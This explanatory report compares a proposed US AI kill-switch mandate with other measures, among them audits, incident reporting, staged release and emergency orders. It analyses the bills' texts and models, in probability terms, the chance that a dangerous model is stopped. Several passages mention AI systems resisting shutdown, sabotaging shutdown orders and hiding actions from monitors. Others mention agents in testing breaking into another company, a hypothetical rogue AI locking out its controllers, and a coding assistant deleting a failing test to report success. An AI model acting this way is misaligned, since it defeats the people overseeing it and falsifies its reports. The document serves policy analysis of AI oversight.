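# Alternatives to a mandatory AI kill switch: staged deployment, audits, incident reporting and emergency orders

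## What would a mandatory AI kill switch require?

An AI kill switch is a technical means of stopping an AI model from running. Any company that runs a model on its own servers already has a crude version, because it can shut the model down. A mandatory kill switch is one that the law requires the developer to keep in working order. Some proposals would also let a government order its use.

In the summer of 2026, no rule required American AI developers to maintain a way of intervening in a model's activity or shutting it off, though MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue* reported that many technology companies had agreed to show US agencies their models early. California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024 as part of a bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. The idea reached Congress in July 2026, the same month that AI agents being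 tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code for other developers.

Other lawmakers would focus instead on releasing powerful models in stages, outside audits, prompt reports of dangerous incidents, or temporary government orders aimed at a particular model. Some of these measures make it possible to stop a harmful model, while others only lower the odds of harm, which may be worth more or less than a kill switch. Comparing them with a kill switch requires a fairly exact understanding of what a shutdown mandate demands. The main American bill demands more than its name suggests in some respects and less in others.

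### Weights, copies and the meaning of "off"

A large AI model consists mostly of its weights, numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights are stored in files. To use the model, someone has to load them onto suitable chips and run the calculation, which engineers call inference. An agent is a model with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line. It runs inference repeatedly, and each output leads to the next action. If the operator stops inference, the agent stops, but anything it has already started elsewhere continues, such as a payment or a program on someone else's machine.

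Control over a model depends on who has a copy of its weights and enough computing power to run it. Users of a hosted model send their requests to servers that the developer controls, so the developer can refuse them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and those copies will still run if the developer deletes the original. A stolen copy of a hosted model's weights will still run too.

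A kill switch would also need to cover unreleased models. Developers run new models internally before releasing them, to test them and to help with research and programming. This internal use is still inference, often with tools attached, so a model can do damage before its release. A switch that only cuts off customers would leave these models running.

"Off" can mean several things. The narrowest is suspending one account, which cuts off a dangerous customer without interrupting anyone else's service. Cutting off all users is broader, though the developer's own staff may still have access. Stopping inference halts the model for everyone who depends on the developer's servers. Shutting the system down would presumably also stop the software around the model, such as scheduled tasks and connections to tools. None of these steps erases the weights, so the developer can reverse all of them.

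### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main proposal in Congress is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. It would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002 and put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the department's cyber-defense arm.

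Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring the companies concerned to "maintain a technical capability" for four actions: stopping inference, terminating user access, suspending access for a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shutting the technology down. The bill defines none of these terms, so the rule would have to distinguish stopping inference from shutting the technology down. A company must be able to suspend any account that either it or the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a serious incident, a violation of any law or a breach of the product's terms of service. The clause requires only the ability to suspend, so a company that declined to suspend an account the Secretary had named would not violate the clause on that ground alone.

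The bill also requires no shutdown drill, no test of the switch and no certificate that it works. The Secretary could investigate a company under the bill's general powers, which include subpoenas, and might write tests into the rule, but the bill leaves that to the Secretary's discretion. The department would have 180 days from enactment, three months past the deadline for the binding rule, to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a system.

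While writing the rule, the Secretary must consider whether to require a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". Policy researchers had used similar language for a range of responses short of shutdown. The responses listed in the bill are slowing the rate of inference, narrowing user access or cutting the model's computing power; disabling one of its capabilities; suspending it; shutting it down; and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also weigh the chance that any of these steps would disrupt critical infrastructure. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says companies would have to be able to cut computing power and disable single capabilities, but the bill only requires the Secretary to consider the framework.

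### Which companies and which models

The Act uses two dollar thresholds to define whom it covers. A "covered technology" is an AI system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing in the United States, regardless of what the developer paid. If cloud prices fall, a system can use more computation before it meets this definition. A "covered entity" is a company that operates such a system, offers it to outsiders through a programmatic interface, hosted service or similar means, and, together with its affiliates, received at least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary would revise both definitions every year, considering the burden on small businesses, capabilities that bear on national security,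 and how developers make weights available.

The revenue test counts past revenue, so a new company with a very capable first model would stay outside the Act until it had a year of large sales. The requirement of an interface or hosted service seems to exclude a developer that only posts weights for download, unless the department stretched "other similar mechanism" to include downloads. Covering such a developer would achieve little, since it cannot stop the copies. Lieu has argued for the bill with hosted systems in mind. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), he says the bill is urgent because "advanced closed-weight models", whose developers do not publish the weights, were already breaking into other companies.

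It is unclear whether the Act covers unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes covered systems as those offered to third parties. But the Act applies the condition of outside access to the company, and its definition of the technology contains only the $100 million test. Under a literal reading, a company that qualifies through a product already on sale would have to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include an expensive model still in the laboratory. A court might instead decide that the whole section concerns only the product that brought the company under the Act. The answer matters a lot for a developer that uses its newest model internally for months, and the annual rule on definitions would be the natural place to give it.

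### What counts as an incident

The reporting duty and the government's emergency power both depend on a "covered incident". The text before the U.S. House of Representatives has four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a covered system down;
- conduct of the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
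- concealment by the system of a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of the last are systems that disobey instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, change their operating rules or safety restrictions without permission, subvert a monitor or shutdown mechanism, or gain unauthorized access to their own weights.

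Only the clause on deaths and damage sets a minimum level of harm. The others describe behavior and, on their face, cover even small events. For example, a coding assistant that deletes a failing test so it can report success has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended. A company must report every covered incident to the Secretary within 15 days of learning of it, so the department could receive many reports unless the rule narrowed the definition. The public would see little of them, because under the bill freedom-of-information laws would not apply to nonpublic information that companies submit.

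An event counts only if it takes place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as testing that uses adversarial methods to find flaws in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions. The exclusion makes sense because testers deliberately provoke models into sabotage and concealment, and having to report each success as an incident would discourage careful testing.

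The exclusion for testing is harder to apply when a test goes wrong. The attack on Hugging Face began inside an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast listed whether the bill would cover such an incident as an open question, while DW said a kill switch would not stop a product in testing, such as the OpenAI model involved. A government lawyer could reply that a test no longer takes place in a controlled environment once the model has escaped. That argument is reasonably strong for "red-teaming" but weaker for "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The exclusion was not Congress's response to the Hugging Face attack, since the copy of the text on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of July 13 and OpenAI disclosed the breach on July 21.

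### The emergency order

The Secretary may issue an emergency order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of the four kinds of covered incident "has occurred". A credible warning that a model is about to cause a disaster is not enough on its own. Supporters have tended to describe a wider power. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes the Secretary ordering the slowdown or shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, written for an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, describes a power to require a shutdown "in the face of catastrophic risks". Both descriptions suggest that the Secretary could act to prevent a disaster.

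How serious this limit is depends on the danger. An incident need not have victims. A model hiding its activity from a monitor is enough for an order, which may well come before any harm. But if a model openly helps a customer plan an attack, the government might have to wait for deaths or damage, because the model conceals nothing and pursues the customer's goal rather than one of its own. The graduated framework would apply earlier, on "evidence of a credible risk", but the Secretary need not include it in the rule about companies' capabilities, and it does not expand the power to give orders. The FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill built mainly on audits, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

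An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and it may include any of the four required actions. The company carries out the order, and Anadolu Agency stressed that Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers. The company must act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the data that systems record as they run), notify operators and users as far as it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review, and report to Congress on the determination and the actions ordered.

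A company that objects to an order has 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not decide within five days, the petition counts as denied. The company also has 60 days from the order's issue to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it. The bill does not specify whether the court case would pause the order. It also sets no date on which an order lapses, so a suspension could last until the Secretary lifted it or a court struck it down.

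Penalties can reach $2 million for each day of an ordinary violation and $20 million for each day of defying the emergency provisions, after notice and the opportunity for a hearing. At the higher rate, a company that only just met the revenue test would owe a full year's qualifying revenue after 25 days. The bill does not scale penalties to revenue, so a much larger company could bear them more easily. The Secretary sets the amount based on factors that include the company's culpability, any previous violations and whether it came forward voluntarily. A trivial violation or technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The Secretary can also refer a case to the Attorney General, who may sue.

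Besides a kill switch, the Act contains an incident-reporting duty, an audit after every order and, if the Secretary chooses, a graduated set of milder corrections. People usually offer these measures as alternatives to a kill switch. The Act has no pre-release measures, such as a staged rollout or an outside judgment on whether a model is safe enough to sell. Replacing it with audits or incident reports would therefore mean giving up the standing capability to stop a model and the government's power to order a stop.

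### Switches without a government order

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone who wants to sell an advanced AI model in the United States to equip it with a kill switch. Kennedy told the Senate that the companies, not the federal government, would decide whether to use the switch, Anews reported. The switch could slow an agent or halt it, according to The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own 'Kill Switch'*.

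This removes the danger that an official will shut down a useful system by mistake or for political reasons, but the law would help only where the company notices the trouble and is willing to bear the cost of stopping. Lieu and Moran's bill also covers companies that are unwilling to stop. However, as long as the company must shut the system down itself, the bill doesn't cover a company that has lost the ability to do so.

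The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already provides for a "stop button", but for a different purpose from a mandatory kill switch. Article 14 concerns human oversight of high-risk systems, which the Act defines largely by use. They include software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure. The provider must design such a system so that the person overseeing it can intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters because a power network controller that simply shut off could be as dangerous as one that malfunctioned.

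Article 14 gives the stop button to the person overseeing the system in use. A bank employee could halt a credit-scoring tool while the general-purpose model beneath it kept serving every other customer. The European Act regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which imposes duties including evaluation, risk mitigation and incident reporting, but does not require a stop button like the one in Article 14. Because a developer could comply with Article 14 in every high-risk product and still have no procedure for withdrawing its most powerful model, the article is not a European precedent for the American bills.

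### Where the bills stand

Neither American bill had become law by late November 2026. Kennedy's went to the Senate floor first. On September 15, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Congress had no timetable for a vote on his bill or on two other AI bills then under discussion. The next day Kennedy tried to get around this by asking for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the mandate was too open-ended and proposed a bipartisan study committee instead, which Kennedy rejected. The objection blocked quick passage without deciding the bill's merits, but this was the last reported action on the bill.

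H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast. Democrats had won both chambers in the November elections, and on November 18 House Democrats chose Lieu as caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post in the House. He wants Congress to pass the bill in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress starts on January 3. Republicans control the House until then, and Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. If the bill doesn't pass by January 3, it lapses and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

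The new majority would be friendlier, but a bill also needs the president's signature or two-thirds of each chamber. Giella (2026) recalled in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Donald Trump had promised before the elections to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, and noted that AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties have some common ground. Lieu was already drafting a second bill, on testing, auditing and disclosure.

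## Why do some lawmakers and critics prefer other duties?

Lieu proposes testing, auditing and disclosure duties in a second bill, in addition to his kill switch. Other lawmakers and critics want duties like these without a switch. Some of them think a switch would be useless or dangerous. Others mostly want something else, such as more public information about AI risks or a single set of national rules for companies. Better drafting can usually resolve objections to a badly drafted switch, so a useful test of each objection is whether it would still apply to a well-drafted one.

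### Who must have a switch, and who may use it

Rand Paul objected in the Senate that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, Anews reported, and he asked whether doctors would have to "build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis".

Thresholds would resolve most of Paul's objection to Kennedy's bill, which covers "advanced" models. The cost and revenue tests in Lieu and Moran's bill would exclude almost any company that sells a prescription checker. But part of his concern remains, because the checker may run on a model that does qualify and would stop working whenever that model stopped. His concern doesn't favor audits over kill switches, since an audit law also has to define whom it covers. Paul didn't ask for audits either. He wanted more study first, which Kennedy said could delay action further.

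In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, a piece for the legal publication Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would order an AI shutdown, what would be shut off and when a shutdown would be justified.

The two switch bills specify who could stop a model. Under Lieu and Moran's bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a stop, while under Kennedy's, only the company could choose one. What gets shut off is less settled, since the Secretary could pick anything from one account to a whole system. The trigger in Lieu and Moran's bill is also loose, because even fairly trivial misbehavior by a model could count as a "covered incident". These questions are less pressing for audits, because a mistaken audit doesn't by itself turn anything off. But any law that lets someone stop a model, including an audit bill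 with emergency powers, has to specify who decides, what gets shut off and what triggers the stop.

### Whether a switch would work

Most experts regard AI kill switches as impractical, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). One reason is that an AI system cannot be shut off at a single point. These systems run on thousands of machines in data centers around the world, with backup systems that preserve the work if one site fails.

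That is a good argument against relying on a literal plug, but Lieu and Moran's bill is about functions such as stopping inference and cutting off users. A developer that serves millions of people already has software that distributes their requests among data centers, and the same software can refuse those requests. The backups exist to keep the service running through accidents, and they shouldn't restart it after its operator has deliberately turned it off. A shutdown would be harder if the operator no longer controlled that software.

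The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario in which a rogue AI has disabled air traffic control across the United States and is working on the electricity grid. The AI has also changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out its human controllers. A kill switch that depended on those passwords would be useless. To work here, it would need credentials and a communication channel that the model couldn't reach, and perhaps a way to cut power at the data centers.

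Human attackers could also target the switch. Someone who wanted to disrupt hospitals or banks might find it easier to turn off a model they all used than to break into each of them. If the law required a switch, attackers would know that every covered company had one. A requirement to act fast might also lead companies to use a single command that an attacker could trigger with one stolen password.

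Companies can already stop their own services, though, so some employees' credentials are already worth stealing. A mandate would add to the danger mainly if it made the control simpler to use or gave more people access to it. Lieu and Moran's bill gives Homeland Security no direct access to companies' servers, so it would not create one master switch for the whole industry. An intruder might still forge a government order. The bill does not specify how a company should authenticate an order or secure the switch, so the department's rule would have to cover both. The rule could, for example, require two people to approve a shutdown, although this would cause some delay. The objection is a better reason to regulate the switch's security than to have no switch, because a company without one would be unprepared for the Examiner's scenario.

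### Harm from a sudden stop

A successful shutdown can also do damage. The Indian Express warns that the effects of an abrupt stop could spread through closely connected critical infrastructure, such as power grids and financial systems. As a model becomes more useful, more services will depend on it, and companies and officials will be more reluctant to stop it.

In a mild example from June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, Britain lost the technology without warning.

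No kill-switch law was in force at the time, so rejecting the bills would not prevent a repeat. A well-designed mandate might have made the stop less disruptive by requiring companies to prepare smaller measures and fallback arrangements in advance. But the required ability to suspend particular accounts would not have been enough, because Anthropic had difficulty knowing which accounts belonged to foreigners. Moving dependent services to a backup would have helped more, but Lieu and Moran's bill only requires the Secretary to consider a framework that includes it. The objection therefore has real force against the bill as written.

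Supporters of audits and staged releases can also argue that preventing an emergency is better than having to stop one, which is true when prevention works. If it fails, someone must still choose between leaving a dangerous model running and cutting off everyone who relies on it. A company that has prepared for a stop will have better options.

### Abuse of the power

An official with the power to stop a model could use that power, or threaten to use it, against a company that had offended the government. The June order made this worry more concrete. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument in Lawfare that officials have great power over frontier AI on national-security grounds, but that the law does not clearly set out when they should use it or what standard they should apply.

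Rozenshtein's point is a reason to distrust any new shutdown power, but it can also support creating one, because the government can already force a shutdown under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. Mondaq calls the legal grounds for such orders "muddled and fragmented" and notes that Britain has similar powers under its Export Control Act of 2002, which is mainly meant to keep sensitive technology from leaving the country. A statute written for AI could specify a trigger and give the company a quick hearing.

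Lieu and Moran's bill would do some of this, but its definition of an incident is broad and its orders have no expiry date. It also would not stop an official from using export controls when those were more convenient. To reduce the risk of abuse, Congress would have to close off the older routes as well as limit the new one, which the FRONTIER Act's emergency provisions attempt to do.

### Copies and foreign models

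Developers cannot switch off a copy of a model that someone else has downloaded. According to Mondaq, shutting down software on a customer's own machine works only if the command can reach the machine remotely and the customer has not tampered with the machine to block it. With an open-weight model, the user can run the weights with different software that ignores the command.

The same article notes that third-party data centers currently host nearly all AI systems, and that disconnecting users works well there. A switch for hosted models therefore covers a large part of the problem, though it would cover less if strong open-weight models became more common. Neither a switch nor audits and incident reports can recall a downloaded copy. Only a decision made before the weights are released can prevent copies, so this objection supports adding checks before release, with or without a switch.

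National borders create a similar gap. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The title refers to superintelligences "created in the US" and expresses a reasonable doubt about what a country can achieve by regulating only the companies within its reach. This doubt matters less in Washington, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American, but it would apply equally to a British audit law.

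### How California replaced its kill switch

California has already had a version of this debate. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, initially covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some expensively modified versions. Before training such a model, the developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown".

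The bill defined a full shutdown as "the cessation of operation" of a covered model's training, and of any covered model or derivative "controlled by a developer". It covered training explicitly, while the four capabilities in Lieu and Moran's bill concern a model's use and a general power to shut the technology down. The limit to models a developer controls excluded copies on other people's machines. Open-source programmers had feared that an earlier draft would make developers responsible for copies they couldn't reach, and the legislature narrowed the text before passing it.

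SB 1047 also contained a second shutdown requirement, for cloud companies. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company operating the cluster would have needed the ability to shut down the resources that customer used to train or run models. This might have stopped a downloaded model running on a large rented cluster, but not one running on the user's own hardware. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, but the state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

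Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, mainly because of what it covered. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was high-risk. He worried about its effect on innovation and wanted rules based more firmly on evidence, but he agreed that California needed safeguards against catastrophic harm.

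These reasons would count equally against a law that required audits of the same companies, so none was specific to the shutdown requirement. Other critics did object to the requirement itself. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that programmers would hesitate to build on open models if somebody could shut them down, a concern that the final definition largely addressed. AI companies complained more about the duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, the lawsuits that might follow, and a single state regulating what they considered a national matter.

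After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, co-led by Li, to recommend a different approach. Their June 2025 report emphasized transparency, outside verification, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of that advice, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must publish information about new models before or when they release them, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

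SB 53 doesn't require developers or cloud companies to have a shutdown capability, and it doesn't require outside audits. Its closest provision to a kill switch requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The state can penalize a company for not following a shutdown procedure in its framework, but SB 53 doesn't require the framework to include one. A company could commit only to investigating incidents and notifying customers. California therefore got more information about the companies but gave up the guarantee that they could stop their models.

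On September 18, 2026, Governor Newsom, who had vetoed the kill switch mandate, ordered a new panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and consider a kill switch as one option, The Indian Express reported. In announcing the panel, he blamed the federal government for failing to create meaningful oversight.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is the main bill in Congress built on audits and reporting. Its name stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, the same day Lieu and Moran introduced their kill switch bill.

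Both bills came two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and called for disclosure, saying such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Lieu and Moran, by contrast, wanted a way to stop the system.

The sponsors' other reasons in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) mostly concern the burden on companies. Obernolte wanted oversight that would not undermine American innovation, and Trahan wanted a single national standard for developers. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised the bill for sparing small companies "one-size-fits-all mandates". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill imperfect and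 only a first step. Nobody quoted in the announcement argued that a kill switch would fail or be dangerous.

The Act has three tiers, and each includes the duties of the tiers below it. The financial tests cover a developer and its affiliates together over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new or substantially modified model; reports of critical safety incidents |
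| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; registration; regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

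The compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the IVO judges whether its safety measures are adequate. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill, estimates that the top tier contains roughly five companies. It also welcomes the new lowest tier, which has no revenue test. An earlier draft based the thresholds on revenue alone, so a well-funded laboratory without revenue could have trained frontier models without having any duties under the bill.

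That closes only part of the gap, because a developer needs both the revenue and the spending to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion and earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier, where it would have to report incidents but would not need a safety framework or an audit. Even so, the FRONTIER Act would cover that laboratory from its first frontier model, whereas Lieu and Moran's bill would not cover it until it had a year of large sales. The FRONTIER Act also expressly covers internal use, and it is unclear whether the kill-switch bill does.

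Newsom's complaint about SB 1047 would still apply to its coverage, which starts from the amount of computing used in training. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

### Whether the Act requires a shutdown capability

None of the FRONTIER Act's nine sections expressly requires a developer to be able to shut a model down. As in SB 53, the closest provision concerns the safety framework, which must explain how the developer identifies and responds to a critical safety incident. The framework must also explain how the developer decides whether to release a model or use it internally. A company could include or omit a tested shutdown procedure under these headings.

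A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and might be able to require a working shutdown procedure as part of incident response. Developers might then argue in court that Congress had considered a kill switch in another bill and left it out of this one. They could also cite the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, which describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as "narrow". An IVO could recommend a shutdown capability to one of the largest developers, but that would depend on its judgment about that company.

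The FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary order a company to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A sensible company would want to be able to obey, since defiance could bring heavy penalties. But the Act does not require companies to prepare for such an order, so the government might learn only in an emergency that a company had no reliable way to comply.

### State law and the November revision

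The Act grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The July bill dropped the three-year limit but confined preemption to transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. On these subjects, states could not adopt or enforce "new substantive obligations" for AI developers. They would keep their general laws, their rules for people and businesses that use AI, their protections for minors, and control over their own purchases of AI.

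The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers existing laws, but the sponsors fairly clearly intend it to. Trahan's summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. The federal bill could therefore displace SB 53, which California adopted after giving up its kill switch.

If Newsom's panel recommended a kill switch and the legislature agreed, California could probably still require developers to be able to shut down their models, because that duty falls outside the three preempted subjects. But the state might not be able to make developers hire an outside auditor to test the switch or report when it failed, because those duties fall within the preempted subjects. Without audits and reports, the state would find it hard to know whether the switch worked.

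Technology companies have long wanted national rules of this kind. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, and the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. Because the estimate covers state AI laws in general, it is poor evidence about the cost of the few that deal with frontier safety.

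On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu would also reject a bill that barred states from exceeding federal standards. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the problem of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. A state might require a kill switch but weaker audits than federal law does, and a court could compare the two laws as a whole or duty by duty.

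The revision also put the bill's bipartisan support in doubt. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The roundup does not list a shutdown capability among the changes.

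LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the original H.R. 9925 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced. Trahan had not published the full text of her revision by November 29.

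## How can one tell whether a substitute is good enough?

Regulators in several fields let a company meet a safety goal by a method other than the one in the rule, as long as it protects people at least as well. This is usually called alternative compliance. To apply it to AI, a regulator would have to know how much protection a kill switch gives, which depends on much more than the switch itself.

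### The steps of stopping a model

Stopping a dangerous model takes five steps. Someone has to notice the danger and decide to act. The operator then has to halt the model and reach every running copy of it, and someone has to confirm that it has stopped.

Let *s* be the chance that the whole sequence succeeds. It is the product of the chances at each step, each one conditional on the success of the steps before it:

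*s* = P(notice) × P(decide, having noticed) × P(halt, having decided) × P(reach every copy, having halted the first) × P(confirm, having reached them all)

If each of the five steps works 90% of the time, *s* is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. About four in ten dangerous situations would then go unstopped, even though no single step looks weak.

A kill switch mainly improves the halting step. If a developer has a perfect switch and never fails at any later step, but notices only 20% of dangerous situations, *s* is 0.2 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1, so the switch stops at most 20% of cases. Noticing twice as many would double *s*, while further work on the switch would not raise it. Good detection also cannot stop a model that nobody can halt. If a monitor catches 95% of dangerous situations but the weights are on strangers' computers, *s* is zero, although the warning may help potential victims defend themselves.

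Confirmation differs a little from the other steps, because a model that has stopped is harmless whether or not anyone checks. But an operator who doesn't check won't find any copy that is still running, so it makes sense to count a stop as a success only once someone has verified it.

The steps also have to finish in time, measured from when the dangerous situation begins, which may be well before anyone notices it. Suppose a model needs six hours to do serious damage, and the staff take four hours to notice, two hours to agree on a shutdown and half an hour to carry it out. Every step succeeds, but the shutdown takes six and a half hours in total, which is too long. An instant switch would save only the last half hour, so the model would still have the six hours it needs.

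The chances have to be conditional because one feature of a situation can affect several steps. Suppose half of all dangerous situations are easy: the model doesn't try to hide, and the operator notices 90% of these cases and halts 90% of those it notices. In the other half, the model is hard to detect and halt, and both chances are 10%. Ignoring the other steps, the operator stops 81% of the easy cases and 1% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. Multiplying the average chance of noticing (50%) by the average chance of halting (50%) would wrongly give 25%. But the 41% is misleading too, because the operator almost never stops the hard cases, which may well be the ones that kill people.

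Some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so an operator who has practiced only on cooperative models may overestimate the chance of halting a dangerous one.

Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act covers the decision to halt an AI system through emergency orders, the halt itself through required capabilities, and confirmation through checks after an order. It does much less to ensure that incidents are noticed. In the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, a company's duty to report begins only when it "becomes aware" of an incident, and the bill does not require companies to monitor for incidents.

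### Two tests for a substitute

Let *p* be the chance that a dangerous situation arises at a company in a given year, and let *s* be the chance that someone stops it if it arises. The chance that a dangerous situation arises and nobody stops it is *p*(1 − *s*). A kill switch raises *s*, while measures such as audits mainly lower *p*.

This allows two different tests. The test of equal overall risk compares *p*(1 − *s*) under the switch with *p*(1 − *s*) under the substitute. The test of equal ability to stop compares *s* alone. They can disagree sharply, as in this invented example:

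| | Chance that danger arises (*p*) | Chance of stopping it (*s*) | Overall risk, *p*(1 − *s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a switch | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.020 |
| With audits instead | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.021 |

Over 1,000 company-years, the companies with a switch would face 100 dangerous situations, stop 80 and fail to stop 20. The companies with audits would face only 30, but they would stop nine and fail to stop 21. The audits nearly match the switch on overall risk, and would pass that test if they cut *p* slightly further, to 0.028. But they would fail the test of equal ability to stop however far they cut *p*.

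The formula also shows how much prevention a substitute needs. A substitute that gives no way to stop a model has an *s* of zero, so it must prevent the same share of dangerous situations that the switch would have stopped. That share is 80% for the switch in the table. It is 20% for the perfect switch of the developer who notices only 20% of dangerous situations, so a switch without good monitoring is fairly easy to replace.

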